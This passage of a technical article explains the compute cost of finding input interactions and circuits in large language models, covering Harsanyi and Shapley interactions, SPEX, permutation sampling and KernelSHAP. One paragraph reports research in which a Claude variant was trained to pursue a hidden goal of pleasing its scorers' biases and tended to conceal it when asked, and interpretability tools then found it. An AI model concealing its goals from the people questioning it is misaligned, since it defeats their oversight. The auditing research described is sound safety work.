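# Computational cost of extracting input interactions and discovering circuits in large language models

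## The two kinds of explanation and how their cost is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Training sets the model's billions of parameters, and no programmer decides what any one of them is for, so nobody can look up the reason for an answer in the model's code. Interpretability research tries to recover that reason. Two families of interpretability methods explain single answers, one by changing the prompt and the other by looking inside the model. The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle for both.

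### One prompt, two questions

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. The model continued with "Austin".

One kind of explanation identifies which input words led the model to predict "Austin". To test this, one can blank out "Dallas", run the model again, and measure how far the probability of "Austin" drops, then repeat the test with "capital" and with both words. Neither word should raise the probability much by itself, because "capital" could refer to the capital of any place, and "Dallas" without "capital" gives little reason to name a different Texan city. The increase that appears only when both words are present is an interaction. Methods of this kind look for the interactions that matter and measure their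 size.

The other kind of explanation describes what the model did with the words. Lindsey and colleagues found that internal features (patterns of activity that stand for recognisable concepts) for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The model also used a shortcut in parallel with this two-step route. To check the Texas step, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A masking experiment could not have identified Texas, because the word is not in the prompt.

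In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat which combinations of inputs matter as the first question to settle, and how the model computes with those inputs as the second. But a search method can cross from one family to the other. The same team also switched off subsets of attention heads, which are parts of the model, and searched for influential combinations of heads with the algorithm they had built for words.

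### Masking, components, edges and circuits

To mask a prompt, the researcher first divides it into n input variables, each of which is kept or masked as a whole. A masked input keeps some variables and replaces the rest with a neutral value. Butler and colleagues give the example "The sequel truly elevated the original", where keeping words 1, 2, 5 and 6 leaves "The sequel", two mask symbols and "the original". Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, instead replace the vector that represents a word with a fixed baseline vector meant to carry no information.

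Each masked input goes through the model once and yields one number. Lou and colleagues use the log-odds of the next token, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. For whole answers, Butler and colleagues measure how improbable the original answer becomes when parts of the prompt are missing. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts these numbers for masked inputs that were not used to build it.

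The researcher chooses how finely to divide the input into variables. Butler and colleagues used words for film reviews, which gave 256 to 512 variables per review, and sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, which gave 64 to 128. Using larger units can considerably reduce the computation needed, because n, the number of input variables, can be far smaller than the number of tokens.

Circuit research needs a similar decision about how to divide the model into components. The models are transformers, which are built from two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process it within each position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a graph. Its nodes are the components, and an edge runs from one component to another if the second takes the first's output as a direct input.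 A component can be as coarse as a layer or as fine as a single neuron at a single token position. Researchers test a component by intervening on it, for instance by replacing its activation with the one it has on another prompt and rerunning the model.

A circuit is a small set of components and edges said to produce a given behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that the term first meant directions in the model's activation space connected by the model's own weights, but many authors now use it for any subgraph whose edges are assigned a strength by some attribution or intervention. Two papers that report circuits may therefore have found rather different things.

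### Who develops the methods, and what for

Much of the theory of interactions comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also produced the paper by Lou and colleagues. The group hopes to distinguish reliable patterns of inference from unreliable ones. Lou and colleagues compared models on the same prompts and found that the interactions two models share tend to involve few words. The unshared interactions, which they regard as closer to noise, tend to involve more words and largely cancel each other out.

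A group at Berkeley around Kannan Ramchandran and Bin Yu works on finding interactions in long inputs, using the algorithms SPEX and ProxySPEX. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why it helps to look beyond single words. GPT-4o mini answered correctly 8% of the time on a version of the trolley problem with the moral ambiguity removed, so that one answer was plainly correct. A standard method that scores words individually attributed the failures to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly helped. SPEX identified a joint effect of four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the failures.

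The main industrial groups studying circuits are at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academic groups study them too (Yu has also co-written a paper on circuit discovery). Neuronpedia hosts a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, EleutherAI and Goodfire AI replicated and extended Anthropic's attribution graphs. One reason Anthropic gave for open-sourcing its circuit-tracing tools is that understanding of AI's inner workings lags far behind progress in capabilities.

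The safety motive for explaining a model is to audit it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a Claude variant to pursue a hidden goal, which was to give answers that suit the biases of the models scoring them. The variant tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found features for it using interpretability tools. Such tools are not yet ready for routine use, as Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

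### The forward pass as the unit of cost

Both kinds of method use most of their computation to run the model, so a natural common unit is the forward pass, which is one run of the model on one input. Kramár and colleagues already count forward passes, and the Berkeley group counts "inferences", which are the same thing.

Nearly all the computation in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so one pass over a text of T tokens takes about 2PT operations in a dense model, which uses all P of its parameters on every token. With 70 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Some large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. For these models, P should count only the parameters that a token uses.

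Attention adds a second term, because it compares tokens with one another and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives operation counts for training a model of typical proportions. Reduced to a forward pass, with L for the number of layers and D for the width of the vectors that pass between them, they amount to

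$$\text{operations per forward pass} \approx 2PT + 4LDT^2.$$

The second term, for attention, is T/(8D) times the first. At a width of about 8,000, the two terms are equal at roughly 64,000 tokens, and the second is negligible on short prompts. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generation model, halves the attention term because each token attends only to the tokens before it, so the two terms are equal at about 128,000 tokens instead.

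Some methods also need a backward pass, which computes gradients, or how much the output would change if a value inside the model changed slightly. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, counts two operations per parameter and token for the activation gradients and another two for the parameter gradients. Training needs both, so people often estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. Interpretability methods don't update the parameters and can skip their gradients, so their backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. This estimate is too low for very long prompts, because both of the matrices multiplied in the attention term hold activations. Both need gradients, so that part of the backward pass still takes twice as much compute as in the forward pass.

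Estimates by Ameisen and colleagues imply that an H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at half its peak speed. At that rate, a single chip would take about 0.3 seconds to run the forward pass described above.

### What grows, and how fast

The amount of computation depends on n, T and L, and also on the number of components, M, and the number of edges between them. M is often very large. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt, because they treat each neuron at each position as a separate component. The number of edges can approach half the square of M, since a component may feed into almost any component in a later layer. Ameisen and colleagues use features as components, with around a hundred active at each token position, so a 30-token prompt gives around 3,000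 components and up to about 4.5 million edges. This is consistent with their remark that even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

For input variables, the number of possible interactions depends on how many words one allows in each.

| Input variables (n) | Pairs | Triples | All subsets (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
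| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

The numbers of pairs and triples grow polynomially, as a fixed power of n. Doubling the number of input variables gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. The number of subsets, in the last column, grows exponentially, doubling with each added variable. At a thousand forward passes a second, running the model on one masked input for every pair among 50 variables takes just over a second, while running it on one for every subset takes about 36,000 years.

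A method whose running time grows polynomially can still be impractical. Testing each Chinchilla neuron with its own forward pass scales linearly with the number of neurons, but at 0.3 seconds a pass it would take over 20 years on one H100. A method can also be practical despite a huge number of candidates. With 100 input variables, there are about 79 million candidate interactions of up to five variables, but SPEX recovers the interactions from about 20,000 forward passes. It can do so because the interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few have a noticeable effect. Circuit discovery also has a huge number of candidates, since M components have 2^M subsets, and complexity theorists have studied when any method can avoid checking them all.

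### Four costs to keep apart

The word "efficient" can mean very different things in different papers. It most often refers to the number of passes needed to explain a model's output on one prompt. For 100 input variables, SPEX needs the 20,000 passes just mentioned, which take about an hour and a half on one H100 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1,024-token prompt above. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. If the explanation should hold for a whole task, researchers average over many prompts, and the number of passes grows in proportion.

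Other methods do most of their computation once per model. Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, before they trace anything. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they estimate that this training takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on an H100. That equals roughly a billion forward passes on a 100-token prompt, enough for 20,000-pass explanations of about 47,000 such prompts. The training is therefore easier to justify for someone with a million prompts to explain than for someone with ten.

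Memory is also a limit, mainly for methods that use gradients. A forward pass alone can discard most intermediate results as it goes, but a backward pass reuses them. By the textbook chapter's figures, storing all of them for a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 takes about 21 megabytes per token. A thousand tokens then take 21 gigabytes, and 100,000 tokens take 2.1 terabytes, far more than any one chip holds. Engineers reduce the memory needed by storing only some of the results and recomputing the others, which takes extra operations. Masking methods avoid the problem because they run only forward passes.

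Somebody then has to read the result. A list of interactions is fairly short, at 50 to 150 per prompt according to Lou and colleagues, though Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than one score per word. Circuits take longer to read. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding one took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and suggested using AI assistance for longer prompts. AI models have become much better at this kind of reading since, but they may not gain much from looking inside a model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how editing a model's prompt would change its behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

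## Exact interaction extraction and its 2^n model runs

The surest way to find every interaction in a prompt is to run the model on every masked version of the prompt. With n input variables this takes 2ⁿ forward passes, so researchers usually apply the method to about ten variables at a time. Many faster methods are designed to get the same numbers from fewer passes.

### The Harsanyi formula on three words

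Suppose a model judges whether the phrase "never fails to impress" is positive. The input variables are "never", "fails" and "impress", while "to" always stays in place. The output v is the log-odds of the answer "positive", so 0 means a probability of 50%, −1 means 27% and 2.5 means 92%. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a word's effect can still be measured when the model is already confident. For example, raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds.

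The interaction of a set S of words is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

where v(T) is the output when the model sees only the variables in T, and |S| is the number of words in S. For a pair, the formula is the output with both words, minus the output with each word alone, plus the output with neither. For larger sets it likewise subtracts everything that smaller subsets already explain. Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call the step from v to I the Möbius transform.

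The outputs below are invented for illustration.

| Words kept | Output v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| fails | −1 | −1 |
| impress | 1 | 1 |
| never, fails | 0.5 | 2 |
| never, impress | 0.5 | 0 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | 2.5 | 1 |

For "never" and "fails", the formula gives 0.5 − (−0.5) − (−1) + 0 = 2. The result is positive because the two words, each negative alone, form a double negative. For all three words, it gives 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 + (−0.5) + (−1) + 1 − 0 = 1, which is what the complete phrase adds beyond its parts. "Never" and "impress" have no interaction because their joint output equals the sum of their separate outputs.

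The interactions inside any set of kept words add up to the model's output for that set. For "never fails" the sum is −0.5 − 1 + 2 = 0.5, and for the whole phrase it is −0.5 − 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2.5. Substituting the formula into the sum for a set T shows why this always works. The output for a subset L with k fewer words than T appears once for every set that contains L and lies within T, and its sign flips with each word added to L. These signs add up to (1 − 1)ᵏ, which is zero unless k is zero, so only v(T) remains.

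Shapley values follow directly from the interactions, since they split each interaction equally among its members. "Never" gets −0.5 + 2/2 + 1/3 = 0.83, "fails" gets −1 + 2/2 + 1/3 = 0.33, and "impress" gets 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, for a total of 2.5. These scores make "fails" look mildly positive. Only the interactions show that it is negative alone and contributes positively only in combination with "never".

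Perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that interactions are faithful to the model, though papers in this field often present it as a guarantee, because 2ⁿ interactions can reproduce any 2ⁿ numbers, including random ones. The stronger claim is that a few interactions are nearly enough to reproduce the model's outputs. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. They ran all the masked versions of each sentence and predicted the outputs from only the 50, 100, 150 or 200 strongest interactions. The predictions matched well, and the error usually fell as they added more interactions. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, likewise found little error when they kept the strongest 3% or 5%.

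### Why every run counts

The interaction of all n variables is a sum of all 2ⁿ outputs, each weighted by +1 or −1. Suppose a researcher skips the run that keeps only "never" and "impress". If its output is 0.5, as in the table, the pair has no interaction and the whole phrase has an interaction of 1. If its output is 1.5, the pair has an interaction of 1 and the whole phrase has none. The other seven outputs are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. For any n, if a single run is missing, the interaction of all n variables could have any value. A method that uses fewer runs must rely on an assumption about the model, such as sparsity in SPEX, or give only an estimate.

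Exact Shapley values also need all 2ⁿ outputs, but with ten variables the weight on each output ranges from 1/10 down to 1/1,260. Leaving out one run therefore often changes a Shapley value only slightly, which is why sampling works well for estimating them.

Extracting the full set of interactions takes exponentially many model runs, but a single pair takes only four, and all the pairs among 100 words take 5,051. However, each of those runs keeps at most two of the 100 words, and how a model handles such a fragment may be a poor guide to how it handles the full prompt.

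Weights of ±1 also magnify errors, because an interaction of k words combines 2ᵏ outputs. If each output carries an independent random error, the typical error of the interaction is 2^(k/2) times as large as the error in one output, or 2 times for a pair of words and 32 times for ten. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in their fine-tuning study, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, that small noise in the output can significantly affect the extracted interactions, especially high-order ones.

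Such an error in the output for one set of kept words changes every interaction that contains those words, raising half of them and lowering the other half by the same amount. This produces many interactions that cancel each other out, many of them high-order. The interactions that Lou and colleagues found in only one of two models follow the same pattern, so some of them may come from the formula rather than from anything the models learned.

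### Model runs and arithmetic

Once the 2ⁿ outputs are known, converting them into interactions takes little computation. Applying the formula to each set separately would involve 3ⁿ terms, but a faster method handles one variable at a time. For every set that contains the variable, it updates the set's value by subtracting the current value of the same set without that variable. After the last variable, the updated values are the interactions. This takes n·2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions, or 12 for the three-word example.

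The times below are for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1,024-token prompt of the previous section, at about 0.3 seconds per pass on one H100.

| Input variables (n) | Forward passes (2ⁿ) | Time for the passes | Subtractions (n·2ⁿ⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 minutes | 5,120 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.5 days | about 10 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 10 years | about 16 billion |
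| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10²² years | 6.3 × 10³¹ |

At 30 variables, the transform takes only 15 subtractions per forward pass. A processor core that does a billion subtractions a second would finish them all in 16 seconds, so speeding up the transform saves almost no time. Extra hardware doesn't help much either, since a thousand chips can handle only about ten more variables than one chip in the same time.

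### AND and OR interactions

The Harsanyi formula works well for words that have an effect only in combination, but it describes interchangeable words clumsily. Qin and colleagues give the example "The service was terrible and the food was awful", where either "terrible" or "awful" is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the output is −2 with either word or both, and 0 with neither. The formula then gives −2 for each word and +2 for the pair, where the +2 only corrects for counting the same evidence twice. Five interchangeable words would give 31 interactions of equal size and alternating sign.

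An OR interaction takes effect whenever at least one of its words is present, so a single OR interaction of −2 covers the whole example. The interactions discussed so far are AND interactions, which need all their words. To use both kinds, the researchers split each output into two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T)=\tfrac{1}{2}v(T)+\gamma_T,\qquad v_{\text{or}}(T)=\tfrac{1}{2}v(T)-\gamma_T.$$

They apply the Harsanyi formula to the first part to get the AND interactions. For the OR interactions they apply it to the second part with the roles of kept and masked words reversed:

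$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v_{\text{or}}(N\setminus T),$$

where N is the set of all input variables. The two parts add up to v(T) for any choice of the numbers γ, so the model's outputs alone cannot settle how to divide them. An optimiser looks for the γ that makes the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR interactions as small as possible. This sum is known as the L1 norm, and minimising it tends to push many interactions to zero. In the restaurant example the sum is 6 with AND interactions alone and 2 with the OR interaction, so the optimiser prefers the OR interaction.

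The optimiser can also subtract a small noise term from each output. Lou and colleagues limit this term to 1% of the difference between the outputs for the full prompt and the fully masked one. But an AND interaction of ten words is computed from 1,024 outputs, and adjustments within the limit can add up to about five times that difference. The fit can therefore remove a large high-order interaction while barely changing any single output. After the fit, the researchers keep only the interactions whose size exceeds a threshold.

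The results are sensitive to γ, which is a problem when comparing two models. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits both models together, adding a penalty that is lower when the models have the same interactions with the same sign. This makes the comparison more stable, but it also makes shared interactions easier to find.

### Ten words at a time

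Lou and colleagues choose ten words from each prompt. If the prompt is longer, they first drop words with little meaning, such as articles and prepositions, and then choose at random from the rest. The other words stay in place as background. They run the 1,024 masked inputs through the model on one A800 GPU in two batches of 512, and fitting the interactions then takes 30 to 60 seconds of CPU time.

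On short prompts, the fitting can take longer than the model runs. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-token sentence, the 1,024 passes require about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which take about one second on an H100.

The prompts were the beginnings of 20 sentences from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, so each model needed at most about 41,000 passes. Ten words allow 2,048 AND and OR interactions, of which 50 to 150, or about 2% to 7%, had a noticeable effect. On average, two models shared between 2 and 22 of the noticeable interactions, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one model. Between the more advanced models, the shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score, by a measure that lets opposing effects cancel.

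The largest models in the study had about 14 billion parameters. Lou and colleagues say they left out larger ones because of computational constraints. Memory is more likely to be the main obstacle than the number of passes. At 16-bit precision, the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, and an A800 holds 80 GB. With ten variables and short prompts, the passes would take only about nine seconds per prompt on the same estimate. Outsiders also cannot use this masking method on closed models, because it replaces the vectors that represent words, and they have no access to those.

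Other studies from the same group are similar in scale. Zhang and colleagues report that extraction took 30 to 50 seconds per prompt, and they repeated it for every saved version of a model to track interactions through fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning removes noise-like interactions within roughly the first 1,000 training steps and then mostly adds new ones. Li and colleagues sampled ten random words from each of 100 sentences, which required 102,400 passes for every pruned version of a model. Their experiments on language models took six to eight hours.

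### Fifty models and five templates

Qin and colleagues tested far more models in a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used 50 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to learn whether trivial formatting changes alter the interactions. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions. The variables are the words of the question and answer options, while the surrounding template, such as "Answers:" and "A.", stays fixed.

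The paper gives no general value of n, but both of its worked examples, including a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, have 13 variables. With 13 variables, extraction takes 2^13, or 8,192, passes. Each question appears in five templates, so it needs 40,960 passes per model, or about two million across all 50 models.

The team used four V100 GPUs with 32 GB each and reports no running time. An H100 would take about ten minutes per question with the 72-billion-parameter model, assuming roughly 50 tokens per prompt. The team's hardware must have been much slower. The model takes 144 GB at the 16-bit precision they used, which exceeds the four GPUs' combined 128 GB, so part of it was presumably stored elsewhere.

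To measure instability, Qin and colleagues divide the change in an interaction between two templates by its average size. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the sign flips. Average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average is equivalent to an interaction growing or shrinking by a factor of about 4.5. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the noticeable interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

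Larger models scored better than smaller ones, and so did models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Models with steadier interactions also tended to give the same answer in every template, which suggests that the measure captures something real. The high-order interactions were the least stable, but this is hard to interpret because the ±1 weights would make them change most even if a new template only changed every output by a small random amount.

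### What the frozen words leave out

Treating most of a prompt as background changes the interactions among the chosen words. If B is the set of background words, the measured interaction of a set S is

$$I_B(S)=\sum_{R\subseteq B} I(S\cup R).$$

It therefore includes every interaction between S and the background. In the three-word example, suppose "never" is part of the background. The measured effect of "fails" is then −1 + 2 = 1, so a negative word looks positive, and the result doesn't show that "never" is involved. The interaction of all three words is likewise measured as an interaction between only "fails" and "impress".

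For longer, open-ended prompts, Qin and colleagues freeze every word on the standard stop-word list from the software library NLTK, so these words, including "not", are never masked. They also merge related words into phrases. In a prompt that asks which characters from a list are "bald or balding", they treat that phrase and each character's full name as single variables. A merged phrase can still be masked as a whole, but any interaction between the words inside it is hidden.

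Ten words cover a smaller share of a prompt's interactions as the prompt gets longer. Ten words from a 30-word prompt include 45 of its 435 pairs and 120 of its 4,060 triples. In a 1,000-word document, ten randomly chosen words have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of including a given pair.

Lou et al. and Zhang et al. reply that their studies don't need a complete list of interactions. They study how interactions are distributed, for instance how much of the total effect comes from low orders, and consider a small set of meaningful words enough for that. Zhang et al. add that language models usually rely on only a few important parts of a text, so fewer than ten segments are often enough for a faithful explanation.

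The reply is reasonable for comparing models, or versions of one model, on the same prompts and the same chosen words, because both sides of the comparison freeze the same remaining words. It is weaker for claims about the distribution itself. Freezing words turns high-order interactions into lower-order ones, as it did with "never", so ten chosen words are not a fair sample of the whole prompt. The point about important segments is also weaker because Lou and colleagues and Li and colleagues pick the words at random from the meaningful ones, not for their importance. The usual test of faithfulness cannot settle the matter, because it masks only the chosen words and so never checks what the others contribute. Someone who wants to know why a model gave one particular answer also cannot rely on averages over many prompts, since the word that decided the answer may be one of the frozen ones.

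## Sampling approximations for Shapley values and low-order interactions

Freezing most of a prompt makes the number of masked inputs, 2ⁿ, manageable but leaves the frozen words unexplained. Another option is to keep every word as a variable and run the model on only a sample of the masked inputs. This works well for Shapley values, because each one is an average and can be estimated from a sample. Interactions are far more numerous, and estimates of them are noisier.

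### Revealing words in random order

Suppose a researcher starts from the fully masked prompt and reveals its words one at a time in a random order. Each word changes the output by some amount, called its marginal contribution, which depends on the words already visible. The word's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all n! orderings. The invented outputs for "never fails to impress" give these contributions:

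| Order of revealing | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails, impress | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| never, impress, fails | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| fails, never, impress | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| fails, impress, never | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| impress, never, fails | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| impress, fails, never | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The averages match the values found earlier by splitting each interaction equally among its words, because an interaction takes effect when the last of its words appears, and each of its words comes last in the same number of orderings.

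Permutation sampling replaces the n! orderings with m random ones:

1. Shuffle the n variables.
2. Run the model on the fully masked prompt, and again after revealing each variable, which takes n + 1 passes.
3. Subtract each output from the next, which gives one marginal contribution for every variable.
4. Repeat with new orderings and average the results.

*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) points out that reusing each output for two neighbouring differences halves the number of passes. The fully masked prompt and the complete prompt are the same in every ordering, so m orderings take m(n − 1) + 2 passes. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many orderings.

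### A budget for 100 variables

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, worked out how many orderings guarantee a given accuracy for one variable. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses a version that covers all n variables at once:

$$m \ge \frac{r^2\,\ln(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and r is the range of the marginal contributions. If the output is a probability, a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r is 2. Estimating all 100 values to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 1,659 orderings, or about 164,000 passes. Those passes take about 13 hours on one H100 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1,024-token prompt used throughout.

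An error of 0.1 is still large, because the 100 values add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.01. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 100 times as many passes, or about 55 days. By the bound in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), keeping the sum of the squared errors over the whole list below ε² takes n times as many orderings as keeping each error below ε.

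These guarantees are pessimistic because they allow for words whose effect swings between −1 and 1. Maleki and colleagues give another bound for when the variance of the marginal contributions is known. If their standard deviation is 0.05, 500 orderings are enough to bring any one value within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Those orderings take about 50,000 passes, or four hours.

Choosing the orderings carefully also reduces the error. One simple method pairs each ordering with its reverse, so a word revealed early in one comes late in the other. Mitchell and colleagues also tested kernel herding, which picks orderings that differ as much as possible from those already used. In theory, its error can fall in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Picking the orderings takes extra computation, but usually little compared with the model runs.

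### KernelSHAP and its successors

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimate Shapley values by regression instead. Their method, KernelSHAP, looks for one number φᵢ per variable such that adding up the numbers of the kept variables predicts the output. It minimises

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Big[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

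and requires the prediction to be exact for the fully masked prompt and the complete one. With all the other masked inputs in the sum, the best φᵢ are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses a sample of them, and every pass helps to estimate all n values.

The weights are largest for masked inputs that keep either very few or nearly all of the variables. With 100 variables, the inputs that keep a single one have about 25 times as much total weight as those that keep 50. KernelSHAP samples inputs in proportion to these weights. Leverage SHAP, introduced by Musco and Witter (2024) in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, first picks the number of variables to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size. On average, its error was half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library.

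Musco and Witter also proved that a number of passes proportional to n log n is enough for a good estimate. For 100 variables, n log₂ n is about 660, so even ten times as many passes would be a small fraction of the 164,000 above. However, the two guarantees differ. Leverage SHAP's guarantee is that the estimate fits the outputs nearly as well as the best additive model does. If strong interactions make even that model a poor fit, the estimated Shapley values can still be inaccurate.

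Estimators published in 2026 are designed to improve accuracy with small evaluation budgets. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses at most 512 evaluations, partly because calls to large models through a paid interface are expensive, and chooses them by Bayesian experimental design. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression to reduce the distortion that interactions cause in single-variable scores. Its method, OddSHAP, did better than Leverage SHAP at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 evaluations, but adding too many terms for the budget made the estimates worse. *ShapleyOG* (2026) compares seven estimators at budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. At 256, its method had an average rank of 1.4 over 14 test problems, compared with 2.6 for OddSHAP and 3.1 for Leverage SHAP. On the 70-billion-parameter model, 256 passes take just over a minute and 8,192 take about 40 minutes.

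### Accurate Shapley values can predict badly

Even exact Shapley values may poorly predict the model's output when words are missing. In the three-word example, adding the values for "never" and "impress" gives a prediction of 0.83 + 1.33 = 2.17, but the model's output with only those two words is 0.5.

The usual measure of such errors is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average output. Over the eight masked inputs, the Shapley values have an R² of −0.23, which is worse than guessing the average. An ordinary linear fit to the same eight outputs also uses one number per word and a constant, but has an R² of 0.56.

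The same happens on real prompts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of film reviews and question-answering prompts on 10,000 random masked inputs per prompt. Butler and colleagues report that, in that work, SHAP scores were much less faithful than LASSO, a linear fit that pushes unimportant coefficients to zero. The R² of SHAP was below zero.

The test favours the linear fit. With 100 variables, about 96% of all masked inputs keep between 40 and 60 of them, so R² mostly measures accuracy on half-masked prompts. KernelSHAP gives those prompts little weight and is constrained to match the complete prompt's score, which a plain linear fit may get wrong. In the example, the linear fit predicts 1.5 for the complete phrase instead of 2.5. So Shapley values are reasonable for dividing up the actual prompt's score, but not for predicting the effect of deleting half the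 words.

### More interactions, and more noise

There are roughly nᵈ/d! interactions of up to d variables. The exact numbers are:

| Input variables (n) | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 21,699 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 79 million |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | about 167 million | about 8.3 trillion |

A regression that assigns a separate coefficient to each interaction needs at least as many passes as coefficients, unless it assumes that most of them are zero. For 100 variables, these passes take at least 24 minutes on the H100 for pairs, 13 hours for order 3 and about nine months for order 5. Fitting the regression also requires more memory as the order increases. At order 3, a table with one row and one column per coefficient takes up about 220 GB.

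Permutation sampling is also less efficient for interactions than for Shapley values. One ordering gives a marginal contribution for every variable, but for the standard Shapley interaction it gives information only about pairs of adjacent variables. With 100 variables, 99 of the 4,950 pairs are adjacent in any ordering, so a given pair is adjacent in about one of every 50 orderings.

Noise further increases the number of passes needed at high orders. The outputs are combined with weights of ±1, so independent noise of variance σ² in each output becomes a variance of 2ᵏσ² in an interaction of order k. Bringing the variance back down to σ² requires averaging 2ᵏ separate measurements of 2ᵏ passes each, so a single interaction takes 4ᵏ passes, or 16 for a pair and 1,024 for five variables. The same problem arises with a deterministic model if the estimator combines outputs from unrelated masked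 inputs, because differences in the other visible words act as noise.

### Faith-Shap, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ

The Harsanyi interaction measures the joint effect of some words when all the others are masked. The Shapley interaction index instead averages their joint effect over different choices of which other words are visible, weighted as in a Shapley value. For "never" and "fails", the joint effect is 2 when "impress" is masked and 3 when it is visible, so the index is 2.5.

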